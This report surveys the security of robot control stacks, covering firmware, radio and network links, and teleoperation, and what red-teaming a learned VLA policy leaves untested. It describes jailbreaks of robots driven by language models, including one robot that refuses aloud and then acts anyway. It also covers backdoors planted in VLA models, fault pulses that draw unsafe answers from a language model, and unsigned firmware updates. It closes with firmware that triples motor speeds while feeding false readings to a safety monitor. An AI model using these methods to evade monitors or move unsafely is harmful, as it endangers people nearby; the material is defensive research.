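# Security of robot control stacks: firmware, communication links and teleoperation, and what red-teaming a robot's learned policy leaves untested

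## The parts of a robot control stack and the ways into it

A robot's control stack is all the hardware and software between a command or a sensor reading and the robot's motors. In many recent robots, one part of the stack is a learned policy, a trained model that turns observations and instructions into actions. A policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The other parts of the stack are motor controllers and their software, radio links, messages between the robot's programs, cloud services, and people who control the robot remotely. These parts carry the policy's output or supply commands in its place.

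Robot security covers what an attacker can do through these parts and how to prevent it. Policy red-teaming, a common way to test a learned policy, is a search for inputs or scenes that make the policy act unsafely. An attacker who controls a radio link or a motor controller doesn't need such an input, because they can command the robot's movements without changing the policy.

### From an instruction to a motor

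In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction "pick up the cup" on a UR10e robot arm using SmolVLA, a small VLA model, fine-tuned on 80 demonstrations. The client gathers the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and sends them to the server in one request. The server runs the model and returns an action chunk, which is a short list of future commands. The client executes 25 commands at 20 per second, then sends the next request with new images. The policy receives no new input during those 1.25 seconds, so it cannot correct the arm's motion until the next request.

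The two halves can run on different machines. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on the Low Frequencies* that when the policy runs on a remote server, every chunk reaches the robot as a message. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), each reply from a remote VLA model contains ten joint positions, which cover about a third of a second of movement, and every request includes the instruction as text. Altering that text can change the next chunk without altering the model.

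An action chunk goes through several steps of software before it reaches a motor. The model in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) outputs how each of a robot's two hands should move from its current position. Robot-specific software then calculates the joint angles for that movement (inverse kinematics) and smooths the transition between chunks. Middleware, which passes messages between a robot's programs, can carry the result onward. Many robots use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) for this, and ROS 2 programs usually exchange data through a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS).

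The motion controller comes next in the stack. The ros2_control manual *Getting Started* describes a typical loop that reads the hardware, updates the controllers and writes the result back to the hardware. Each controller compares its target value with the value the sensors measured and computes its next output from the difference. Firmware on the motor's own controller turns that output into electrical signals that move the joint.

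Sensor data comes back through many of the same parts. A sensor in the joint measures its angle, firmware puts the reading on a cable, a driver hands it to the motion controller, and the middleware passes it to the policy along with the camera images. The control loops run at very different speeds. In the humanoid system described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one model interprets requests such as "pick up the cups", a second sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Humanoid's *KinetIQ* runs a whole-body controller at 50 updates a second, above a simpler layer at 1,000. A false joint reading can therefore make the fast controllers send wrong commands well before the policy's next decision, and the policy may then receive the same reading. Figure's third model is a neural network that replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written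 code, so the learned part reaches further down the stack in some robots than in others.

The software around a policy can change what the robot does even without an attack. In one simulated task, putting a soup container in a basket, Nguyen and colleagues raised SmolVLA's successes from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10 by matching the numerical precision of one preprocessing step to that of the reference software. They did not change the model's weights. The mismatch in precision had caused errors large enough to reverse the command to the gripper.

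### Four layers, and other ways to divide the stack

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a robot control stack into four layers. The physical layer holds the sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level communication. The system and middleware layer sits above it and holds the real-time operating system, drivers, communication buses, ROS and DDS. The decision layer covers perception, planning, control and the learned policy. The cloud and data layer, at the top, holds remote updates, training infrastructure, shared datasets and the data that robot fleets send back.

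A command can move up through these layers as well as down. Feng and colleagues place control in the decision layer, beside the policy, so the cup command may leave that layer, cross the middleware, return for motion control and then go down through the drivers. Running the policy on a remote server adds a network link from the top layer partway along this route. The layers are more useful for locating a fault or an attack than for following a message.

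Feng and colleagues call their scheme one decomposition among several, and describe what some of the others leave out. The familiar division into perception, planning and control, for instance, follows the task but omits the cloud and the history of the data. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, use seven layers for humanoids, one of which is a "social interface" of speech and gesture. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, use no layers and instead map the data flows of a ground robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud. They draw one boundary around the robot and another around a nearby server, and mark six points where data crosses these boundaries. This is probably the most practical of the three schemes for an attacker, since each crossing is a possible way in.

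### Basic terms

NIST, the US standards institute, describes firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power goes off. In a robot, it starts the controllers and drives the motors and sensors. Someone with root access to the robot's main computer has unrestricted control of its operating system and can read its files, replace its programs and change its settings. Those settings can include physical limits. Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) note in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* that robots usually keep their joint limits in an ordinary file, and that an attacker who can write to that file could remove the limits.

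Two checks determine whose commands a robot accepts. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", and authorisation as verifying that a requested action "is approved for a specific entity". A robot that authenticates its programs without authorising their actions would let a verified camera program send commands to the arm, even though that program should not control it.

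Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. The sender can also compute a digital signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the message came from the private key's owner and has not changed since. Manufacturers can sign firmware so that a controller refuses altered versions. Neither technique shows that a message is recent. An attacker may record a genuine, signed command and send it again an hour later, when someone is standing in the way, unless the message also carries a time or counter that the robot checks.

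A safety function is a mechanism, such as an emergency stop or a force limit, meant to prevent injury whatever the main controller commands. Feng and colleagues say that an industrial robot's emergency stop should not rely solely on ordinary application commands. They also note that safety functions may depend on programmable or networked components, in which case the path from the stop button to the brake needs its own protection.

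### Accidents and attacks

A contributor to the robotics forum thread *How susceptible is ros2 to cyber attacks?* distinguishes two terms that newcomers often confuse. Safety aims to keep the robot from harming people and its surroundings, while security aims to keep people and surroundings from modifying the robot's behaviour. Feng and colleagues make the traditional distinction by cause, with safety covering random faults and unintended interactions and security covering deliberate attacks. They add that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both.

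Nagaraja and colleagues use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to show how security and safety overlap. An attacker can fire pulses at the sensor so that an obstacle seems to appear or vanish, and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perceptual failure. The robot may swerve or collide whether the cause is an attack or an accident. They therefore list safe physical behaviour as a security objective in its own right, alongside the usual aims of keeping data secret, unaltered and available.

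Engineers still need different evidence for attacks than for random faults. The rate of random sensor faults is a poor guide to how often an attacker will cause one, because the attacker can choose the moment. Security measures can also make a robot less safe. Encryption and authentication take time, as Feng and colleagues note, and delay in a real-time control loop can be dangerous. For collaborative robots, which work beside people, the objectives in the University of York's *cobots threat modelling* include letting operators carry out emergency procedures quickly, which a badly placed password prompt would prevent.

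### Where an attacker can stand

Security advisories commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which records how close an attacker must get. OpenSSF's *Adjacent Attacker* (2024) lists the four levels: physical contact, local access, a shared network, and a remote network up to the internet. A flaw scores higher if it can be exploited from farther away, on the assumption that more people can attack across a network than can touch the device, according to the version 4.0 text reproduced in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*. That assumption is slightly weaker for robots. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less", since anyone in a hospital or a public venue may be able to walk up to one. For robots it also helps to separate radio range from a shared network, and to add the supply chain, for which the scale has no level.

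An attacker with physical access to a robot first reaches its ports, storage, cables and the debug connectors that engineers use to inspect a chip. Feng and colleagues warn that an unprotected debug connector can let an attacker halt the processor and read or change its contents. Nagaraja and colleagues cite a demonstrated device that sits on the cable between camera and computer and alters the images before any software receives them. No check on the software would catch this attack, because the software correctly processes the altered images.

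An attacker within radio range can first reach the services that respond to requests before anyone has logged in. Many robots use Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio protocol, for first-time setup, and attacks using the wireless flaws that researchers found in Unitree's robots start with this setup connection. The attacker can also jam the robot's Wi-Fi or send false signals to its satellite-navigation receiver without breaking into any computer.

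An attacker on the same network can reach the messages, which may be the robot's internal ROS 2 traffic, if it extends beyond the robot, or the action chunks that arrive from a policy server. Feng and colleagues describe an attack in which an unauthenticated program joins the DDS network and sends a forged speed command that drives the motor out of its safe range. This attack does not involve the learned policy.

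An attacker coming from the internet or the cloud usually reaches an account or a service before reaching a robot. According to Moulard and colleagues, a robot's normal contacts include a remote operator with a phone application, a cloud developer, and a cloud service that sends commands automatically. An attacker who takes over one of these gains its permissions. One service may also manage a whole fleet, so a single break-in can reach many robots.

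An attacker in the supply chain can compromise a robot before it arrives by altering its outside software packages, drivers, pretrained models, firmware or chips during development or distribution. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses a third-party tracking program to follow a person, at a speed proportional to the person's distance. A malicious tracker can report that the person is very far away, which makes the robot suddenly accelerate towards someone close by. Every message comes from a program that the owner installed and the robot accepts. Testing before delivery may also miss the tampering, because, as Feng and colleagues explain for chips, the added logic can stay inactive until a particular trigger occurs.

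Attackers start from these positions and move further into the system. Nagaraja and colleagues assume that an attacker begins with no privileged access and combines several footholds. Surve and colleagues describe how a change made through a debug connector can distort the robot's estimate of its own state, which then distorts its high-level decisions without any further break-in.

### Reading, altering and blocking

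From any of these positions, an attacker can try to read data, alter it or block it, and each affects a robot differently. The table follows an analysis by Nagaraja and colleagues of a robot that receives its plans over a wireless link. They have not yet validated this design study on a physical robot, so it shows what is possible in principle but not how often attacks succeed.

| Data on the move | Reading | Altering | Blocking |
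|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the user | Reveals the task and its location | Slips hidden directions into a normal request | Keeps the real user's commands out |
| Commands to the robot | Reveal intent and timing | Move the robot differently, or repeat an old command that is no longer safe | May leave the robot repeating its last action |
| Status and sensor data from the robot | Reveal its position and surroundings | Report a failed avoidance manoeuvre as a success, or hide an object | Deprives the planner of a current picture |

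An attacker who can only read data cannot move the robot, but can learn when and where to act. Being able to alter data gives an attacker the most control. In the UR10e set-up, a forged chunk of actions would run for up to 1.25 seconds before the policy received an image of the result.

The effect of blocking, or denial of service, depends heavily on what the robot is doing. Nguyen and colleagues added delays of up to two seconds to each chunk sent to ALOHA, a two-armed robot at a table, and it still succeeded in at least 9 of 10 attempts in every condition. The scenes were nearly still, and the robot waited between chunks. A robot that must balance can't wait like this. Surve and colleagues report an experiment in which delays of microseconds made a small humanoid's balance loop, which runs 1,000 times per second, miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over. The effect also depends on the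 form of the command. Moulard and colleagues recommend commands that tolerate a lost connection, such as a destination instead of a speed. A robot that loses contact on its way to a destination can stop when it arrives, while one that holds a set speed keeps going until something else stops it.

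## What red-teaming a learned policy tests and what it takes for granted

Policy red-teaming does not normally tamper with a robot's firmware, messages or network links. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method in enough detail to show which parts of the control stack the method covers.

### How RedVLA finds unsafe scenes

The method starts from a task that the policy can normally complete, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. Zhang and colleagues define red-teaming as a search for a new starting scene s₀′ and a new instruction l′ that

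maximise E[J_C], subject to E[J_R] ≥ δ.

J_C is the total safety cost of a run, which rises when the robot breaks a chosen safety rule. J_R is the total task reward, and δ is the smallest reward that counts as success. E is the average over many runs, since the policy and the physics both vary a little each time. Without the constraint, the search could return scenes in which no robot could do the task, and these would reveal little about the policy.

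In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues search more narrowly than the definition allows, keeping the instruction fixed and adding one hazardous or fragile object to the scene. They first run the policy in the ordinary scene and record where the gripper travels, grasps and moves back and forth. They place the object in one of these areas because policies often ignore objects placed elsewhere. Then they run the policy again, find where the gripper came closest to the object or closed nearest to it, and move the object about a centimetre towards that point. They repeat this until the robot breaks the rule or they reach ten rounds. The search uses only the robot's movements, so it needs no access to the model's weights.

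Zhang and colleagues tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, VLA-Adapter-Pro, π0 and π0.5 in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The attack success rate, the share of runs in which the robot broke the chosen rule, ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. It averaged above 95% when a single event was enough to break the rule, and 66.1% when one event had to follow another.

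The more capable models were generally more vulnerable to the attack. It succeeded in 90.5% of runs against OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks, and in 64.9% of runs against OpenVLA, which completed 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following may make unsafe behaviour more likely. Part of the difference may also arise because a robot that often fails to reach the objects has fewer chances to mishandle them.

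The feasibility requirement is looser in practice than in the formula. The formula constrains the reward that the policy itself earns in the altered scene, but in one group of scenes, none of the six models completed the task in any run because they went for the added object instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving a single object still leaves a safe way to do the task. Their scenes therefore show that the policy missed a safe solution, which is a fair criticism even when the policy fails the task.

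In a further check on real Franka robot arms, π0 and π0.5 completed three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. When a knife lay on top of the target object or cups stood along the arm's path, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of the ten trials for each task.

Zhang and colleagues used the unsafe runs to train a guard for π0. The guard is a small neural network that reads the policy's internal activity at each step, estimates the risk and stops the robot if the estimate is too high. On tasks included in its training, it cut attack success from 90.9% to 31.4%. On new tasks, attack success fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and the robot's success at ordinary tasks fell by 10 percentage points.

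### The two paths that the test treats as faithful

In the equations that Zhang and colleagues use, the policy π reads the state of the world sₜ and the instruction l, and chooses an action aₜ. That action goes straight into the physics P, which produces the next state:

aₜ ~ π(sₜ, l), then sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ, aₜ).

A real robot has hardware and software on both sides of the policy. Two more functions make this visible:

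oₜ = g(sₜ), then aₜ ~ π(oₜ, l), then uₜ = h(aₜ), then sₜ₊₁ ~ P(sₜ, uₜ).

Here g is the path from the world to the policy, through the sensors, their firmware, the cables and the middleware. Its output oₜ is what the policy receives. The path from the policy to the motors is h, which includes any network link, the middleware, the motion controller and the motor firmware. Its output uₜ is what the motors do. RedVLA's equations are the special case in which g conveys the state of the world correctly and h carries out the policy's actions unchanged.

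An attacker who controls a link or a controller replaces h with another function h′. In the extreme case, h′ discards the policy's actions and sends the attacker's commands, so a robot running OpenVLA would move in the same way as one running π0.5, despite the 30-point gap between their scores. If h′ only adds a small error to each command, the policy may detect and correct the arm's drift, so the outcome depends on both the policy and h′. RedVLA measures neither case, so a good score on it cannot by itself support a claim about the whole robot.

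The guard has the same limit because it reads the policy's internal activity, which looks normal if the attacker changes the commands after they leave the policy. Even when the guard detects a risk, if its stop command travels to the motors by the same route as the actions, an attacker on that route can block it.

In an attack on g, the policy still chooses the actions, but from false data. RedVLA also varies the data, but only by moving a real or simulated object, so every image and joint reading in the test matches some possible arrangement of the world. An attacker who controls the joint sensor's firmware could produce a reading that contradicts the camera, which moving a knife will never do.

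The Franka trials used real cameras, controllers and motors, all in working order and not under attack. The trials show that the unsafe behaviour carries over from simulation to a real arm, but they don't test how the arm behaves when g or h is false.

### What other attacks on policies change

Many other attacks change the instruction. Some robots use a large language model to turn requests into plans, and a jailbreak is a wording that gets such a model past its safety training. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, credit RoboPAIR, an automated search for such wordings, with the first jailbreaks of a commercially deployed robot. Its developers jailbroke robots including the wheeled Clearpath Jackal and the four-legged Unitree Go2. Another attack, BadRobot, used only spoken requests. It showed that a robot may refuse aloud and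 then carry out the unsafe action anyway, a weakness that text-only tests miss. SABER changes a VLA model's actions by making small, plausible edits to the instruction, without altering the model's weights or the robot's controller.

Conversely, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that many jailbreaks that succeed as text fail physically, because the robot can't reach the object, lacks the skill or hits a collision limit. Counting every missing refusal as a successful attack therefore overstates the danger. To avoid these failures, POEX, another attack in their survey, searches for wordings that lead to a plan the robot can execute.

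Other attacks change what the robot sees. Printed patches and specially textured objects can make a VLA model fail its task, and the model can also mistake a misleading sign for an instruction and follow it. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) compared 12 attacks on 13 models that answer questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next. The models answered 67.1% of the unaltered cases correctly. Adding adversarial instructions to the text prompt had the highest average success rate, at 64.8%, and the most effective image perturbation reached 54.6%. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The benchmark scored only the models' answers and did not test whether the attacks would change a robot's movements.

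Attacks on training data plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the robot meets a particular trigger. BadVLA, for example, makes a model respond to a trigger in its camera images but perform normally on clean ones. SilentDrift hides small errors in chunks of actions, and INFUSE is designed to survive later fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues warn that good performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence against a backdoor, because attackers deliberately preserve that performance.

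The jailbreaks, image attacks and backdoors all cause harm by making the policy choose a bad action. None of them requires a false motor controller or a forged command, and their success rates don't show how vulnerable a robot is to either.

### Where the research effort goes

Gong and colleagues classified 96 papers on robots that use foundation models, which include large language models and VLA models. They sorted the papers by the layer where the risk or defence enters the system. Their tables list 46 studies of security risks, of which 25 concern the model itself, 9 the rest of the robot, and 12 its surroundings, such as cloud services, networks and suppliers. Only two of the nine studies on the rest of the robot deal with attacks on middleware.

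The tables also list the component that each study targets. None of the 46 studies targets the motion-control module. Only one targets the execution module, which drives the hardware, and it does so by changing an object's shape so that the gripper loses its hold. The tables therefore contain no attack that enters through a motor controller.

Liu and colleagues counted 58 attacks and 61 defences, collected up to August 15, 2026. The table gives their figures. One paper can appear in several rows.

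| Part of the system | Attacks (of 58) | Defences (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tool calls | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Models, training data and their suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Reasoning inside the model | 12 | 10 |
| Signs and text in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
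| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| Estimated world state, position and joint angles | 4 | 8 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Firmware and teleoperation have no separate rows. Most of the 29 attacks on actions enter through an image, an instruction or training data and end in a wrong action, so they are not research on the path h. The same is true of at least four of the five attacks on execution control. FreezeVLA, for instance, makes a robot stop moving by altering the images its policy receives.

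Both surveys cover robots with foundation models, so their counts leave out much of the older research on robot security. The surveys also overlap, because Liu and colleagues used the survey by Gong and colleagues as one of their starting points. The counts are good evidence of how researchers who study AI-driven robots divide their attention, but they don't measure how much is known about robot firmware.

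*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of more than 500 papers, has a similar gap. Its 13-entry table of threats has one entry on sensor spoofing and jamming but none on firmware, network links or teleoperation, although the survey does include some attacks on hardware.

Benchmarks follow the same pattern. Of the seven other benchmarks that Lou and colleagues compare with REDPHYS, five red-team models without physical scenes and two use physical scenes without red-teaming. REDPHYS does both, but it changes only the models' inputs. In their survey, Liu and colleagues propose a unified benchmark that would also cover false state estimates, poisoned memory, altered actions and messages between robots. But their list of what it should cover at minimum still leaves out middleware and networks, which they call a pronounced weak spot.

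### Why the rest of the stack is left out

Some researchers, such as Lou and colleagues, state this limit. They write that their attacks affect external inputs and that they score only final outputs, and they mention deployment as a separate attack surface. More often, researchers leave the limit unstated. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) write in *FATCAT* that existing safety evaluations share an "unexamined assumption" that the hardware computes correctly and that nobody has tampered with it.

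Liu and colleagues say the counts are uneven because VLA models are popular and because researchers can fairly easily build numerical benchmarks for images and actions. In RedVLA, for example, Zhang and colleagues could run each scene ten times with different random seeds and report a percentage. A missing password check on a robot's radio link doesn't produce a figure like this, since anyone who knows about it can usually exploit it every time. A security researcher would report the flaw, the affected versions and the access needed, which are hard to put in a table beside a success rate.

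The other likely reasons are inferences from facts that researchers report. One is that learned models are easier to obtain than firmware. Of the eight VLA systems that Gong and colleagues list, five have publicly available code, weights or data. A research group can download such a model and test it the same day, but to study a manufacturer's firmware it usually has to buy the robot and extract the software.

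Simulators probably add to the problem. Liu and colleagues note that simulation often idealises vision, dynamics, communication delays and safety stops. A simulated arm has no firmware to alter or radio link to intercept, so tests in simulation cannot cover attacks on either.

Professional specialisation may also matter. Machine-learning researchers know how to search for bad inputs, while firmware analysis and radio security belong to other fields with their own methods and conferences. Researchers on each side also narrow their questions. Horvath and colleagues, for example, who attack chips, exclude attacks through the wording of prompts from their study. Feng and colleagues warn that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and actuators. They also say the industry concentrates on accurate algorithms and low cost, and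 often adds security as an afterthought.

Researchers also have a good scientific reason to leave out the rest of the stack. To learn whether a policy is at fault, they have to hold everything else constant. Horvath and colleagues disturb only the model, leaving the cameras and the arm alone, to find out whether a corrupted model is enough to cause unsafe motion. The omission is reasonable in a study of the policy, but it becomes a problem when someone treats the result as an assessment of the whole robot.

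### Attacks that are hard to place

The line between the policy and the rest of the stack is less clear for some attacks, such as sensor spoofing. If someone puts a misleading sign in front of the robot, the camera captures it correctly, so g is still faithful and a scene search could include the sign. A laser attack on LiDAR makes the sensor itself produce false readings, even though all of the robot's software is genuine. An attacker can also leave the sensor alone and forge the position estimate that the robot computes from its readings. Liu and colleagues treat these as different attack surfaces, and the forged estimate belongs to a group with only 4 of their 58 attacks.

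Policy tests can cover part of this by giving the policy false readings. *Phantom Menace*, which both surveys include, tested VLA models against physical attacks on sensors, in simulation and on a real robot. Such tests show how a policy reacts to particular false readings, but not all those that an attacker inside the stack could produce, since that attacker doesn't have to fool a sensor from outside. To change individual pixels, an attacker has to get between the camera and the policy. A benchmark that supplies the altered image directly assumes the attacker has already done this.

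FATCAT is harder to classify because it changes the policy while the robot is running. Horvath and colleagues ran SmolVLA, the small model from the cup example, on a computer attached to a six-joint arm, and asked it to put a red cube in a box. They used an electromagnetic pulse near the computer's chip to corrupt a few of the model's values as they moved to or from memory. The attacker needs physical access to the chip but no password, and the model file on the disk stays intact.

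Most single pulses had little or no effect. When Horvath and colleagues targeted the stage in which the model processes its images and instruction, 16.3% of pulses produced invalid numbers. The standard software would then stop the robot, but they had changed it to continue with the previous plan. Another 3.8% changed the planned joint angles by at least 10 degrees, in a motion that looked ordinary and stayed within the joint limits. Only 0.3% produced erratic plans, some of them extreme. In the largest case the arm drove into its own end stop, and in another it lunged towards a hand reaching into the box. It recovered within about two seconds, when the next correct chunk of actions arrived.

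A pulse while the model was loading had longer-lasting effects, because the fault remains until someone shuts the robot down or reloads the model. Horvath and colleagues tried this 163 times and corrupted the model in 17% of the attempts. Most of the corrupted models produced invalid numbers, which the standard software would have caught. A third of the corrupted models, or about nine, produced erratic plans that differed from the correct ones by 106 to 192 degrees.

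This attack leaves g and h faithful but replaces π with a different policy, π′. Policy red-teaming therefore also depends on a third assumption, that the model running on the robot is the one that was tested. Checking the file on disk would not reveal the change. Horvath and colleagues recommend also checking the weights in memory, which should catch a model corrupted while loading. This check would probably miss a pulse that garbles a value only as the chip reads it, because the stored copy is still correct.

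Tests of a model's refusals depend on the same assumption. Horvath and colleagues also aimed pulses at a computer running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model trained to refuse harmful requests. With up to 50 attempts per request, they got unsafe answers to 97 of 100 requests without changing the requests' wording.

Poisoned teleoperation data is a hard case for another reason. Developers often train a policy on recordings of a person controlling a robot remotely, and some buy these recordings from outside companies. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest supplier whose recordings show only safe behaviour. The supplier alters the video frames too slightly for a person to notice. A policy trained directly on these recordings would be safe.

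The harm comes from a world model, which predicts or generates video of what a robot would see. Developers use world models to create extra training data from a small number of recordings. The altered frames can make one kind of world model generate a dangerous demonstration instead of the task the developer described. In another kind, which acts as a simulator, the predictions break down unless the robot takes the attacker's preferred action. A policy trained in this simulator learns to take that action when it sees a trigger object.

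Rathbun and colleagues planted a complete backdoor in a policy trained by trial and error inside a world model, a learned simulator, but they have only a proof of concept for VLA models. The attack requires full access to the world model, including its internal calculations. They consider such access plausible because world models are so expensive to train that most developers would use a public one.

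This attack starts with teleoperation but leaves a backdoor in the policy. When the robot is running, its sensors, links and motors can all work correctly while the policy does what the attacker trained it to do. Red-teaming could therefore find the backdoor if the tests include the trigger. RedVLA adds one object to each scene and moves it towards the gripper, so it would expose the backdoor only if the testers happened to choose the attacker's trigger as that object.

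## Firmware compromise

Firmware compromise is an unauthorised change to the low-level software stored on a robot's controllers. Unlike a stolen password or a one-off forged command, the change survives a restart, because the controller loads the altered software from storage whenever it starts. It also sits below the learned policy, on the path that carries actions to the motors or the path that carries sensor readings back. Changing a stolen password locks the attacker out, and the next genuine command usually overrides a forged one, but neither step removes altered firmware.

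Most robots also have a main computer with a full operating system, and researchers often call the software stored on it "firmware" too. Altered software there can last just as long, although it may run at the same level as the policy instead of below it.

### How an update reaches the robot

Attackers can exploit the update process that manufacturers use to change firmware. The manufacturer builds a firmware image, a file that combines its own code with outside packages. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the image changes, and signs the hash with a private key. A server, a phone app or a USB stick then delivers the image and the signature to the robot. The robot checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. It should also reject an image older than the one it has, since an old image can be genuine and still contain a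 known flaw. The robot then writes the image to storage and restarts. With secure boot, the robot's hardware checks the software again at every start.

Each step can fail. An attacker who gets into the build computers or one of the outside packages can add code before the manufacturer signs the firmware image, which then passes every later check. An attacker who steals the private key can sign any image.

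Some manufacturers rely on encryption to authenticate firmware updates when they need a signature. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes this flaw in the Go2 and other robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. Unitree encrypts its updates, but attackers can obtain the key material and alter an update, and the robot will still accept it. Encryption of this kind doesn't show who wrote the update, because anyone with the key can produce one.

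Insecure delivery matters less if the robot checks signatures, since an altered image would fail the check. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that holds on by suction, has neither secure delivery nor signature checks. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues found in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) that it downloads firmware over unencrypted HTTP, so an attacker on the network path could replace the file. The robot also accepts firmware data over BLE without authentication or a signature check. The researchers confirmed this with harmless test data, so the test doesn't show how an altered image would behave once it ran.

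An attacker with physical access may be able to skip the update process. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) connected a computer to the Go2's USB port and used a maintenance mode of its main chip to copy the robot's stored software. The same mode allows software to be written without a password, and the robot has no secure boot to reject altered software. The attacker needs to reach the port only once, and the owner then has no way to verify what the robot is running. Huang and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned AI model can't make up for weaknesses like this.

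Better protection already exists on commercial robots. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes one four-legged robot with a signed hash tree. In such a scheme, the manufacturer hashes each block of the software, repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one value remains, and signs that value. The robot can then check each block separately.

### Why a checksum does not stop forgery

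The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, checks its updates only with a checksum called CRC16. CRC16 treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a simplified form of division, and keeps the 16-bit remainder. The robot repeats the calculation and compares the results. A randomly garbled file has roughly a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, because a 16-bit remainder has that many possible values.

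An attacker's firmware file always passes a check that relies only on a checksum sent with the file. The checksum calculation is public and uses no secret, so the attacker can modify the firmware, compute a matching checksum and send both. A longer checksum or a strong cryptographic hash would fail in the same way if it arrived with the file. An attacker can't forge a signature this way, because producing a valid one for the modified firmware requires the manufacturer's private key.

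The HOBOT has a similar weakness in its BLE commands, which carry a single check byte that anyone can calculate. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found the exoskeleton's firmware files at predictable public addresses, which makes them easy to study. They describe no test in which altered firmware ran on either robot, so they have evidence of missing checks but not of injuries. A compromise could still be serious, because the HOBOT hangs from a window and the exoskeleton moves a person's legs.

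These are old mistakes. The security company IOActive had already found unsigned robot firmware in 2017, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a researcher who contributed to the study of the two consumer robots.

### A false display and a blocked repair

In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues showed in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* how altered firmware could mislead the operator of an ABB IRB140, a six-axis factory arm. The robot's main computer plans movements, an axis computer drives the motors, and the operator holds a teach pendant, a heavy-duty tablet with a joystick. At every start, the pendant and the axis computer download their firmware from the main computer and run it without checking its origin. If an attacker has replaced the firmware on the main computer, restarting the robot therefore loads the attacker's version again.

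Quarta and colleagues used flaws in the main computer's login system to place altered pendant firmware on it. After a restart, the pendant showed manual mode with the motors off, while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could then start a program that moves the arm while an operator who believes the screen is approaching it.

In a separate experiment, they halved the setting that determines how strongly the arm's first joint corrects its position errors. The arm strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres, which an operator might not notice but which could ruin a part in precise work. They made this change in a configuration file, so an attacker doesn't always have to rewrite firmware to alter low-level motion.

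The attack did not affect some of the robot's safeguards. The emergency stop connects electrically to a separate safety board that users cannot reprogram, and the arm worked inside a cage. ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot, needs no cage, and its operators switch between manual and automatic mode on the pendant's screen. Quarta and colleagues had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its code that altered pendant software could switch the mode without the operator.

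The researchers also avoided experiments that might break the arm. For the most destructive attack, they prepared false calibration files and asked a lab technician to judge the effect, so the evidence for that attack is expert opinion. ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws they reported.

Altered software can also prevent its own removal. In 2018, IOActive demonstrated ransomware, malware that disrupts a system until the victim pays, on SoftBank's humanoid robots NAO and Pepper. According to IOActive's *Robots Want Bitcoins Too*, attackers could get in through an undocumented function that runs commands remotely, alter the modules for movement and video, and disable both the factory reset and the firmware update. The changes were on the robots' main computers, above the motor controllers, but would survive a restart or a reset.

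Repair could be slow even without an attack. When IOActive's robot malfunctioned during the research, IOActive had to ship it to the United States at its own expense and wait a couple of weeks. SoftBank had known about the undocumented function since January 2017, and IOActive knew of no fix when it published the attack a year later.

### A safe request and an unsafe movement

Altered firmware could change a robot's motion and hide the change by reporting false readings. Suppose a policy asks an arm's shoulder joint to turn at 0.2 radians per second, and a monitor on the main computer stops the arm if the reported speed exceeds 0.3. Altered firmware on the motor controller multiplies every requested speed by three but reports the requested speed as the measured speed. It also calculates a false joint angle from the requested speeds, so the reported angle and speed agree.

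The compromised firmware triples each action, which is h′(aₜ) = 3aₜ in the notation used earlier for policy tests, and bases the joint readings in oₜ on the request instead of the real joint. If the policy works in chunks of 1.25 seconds, as in the UR10e set-up, the joint should turn 0.25 radians before the next camera image arrives, but it turns 0.75 radians. A hand 80 centimetres from the joint travels 60 centimetres instead of 20.

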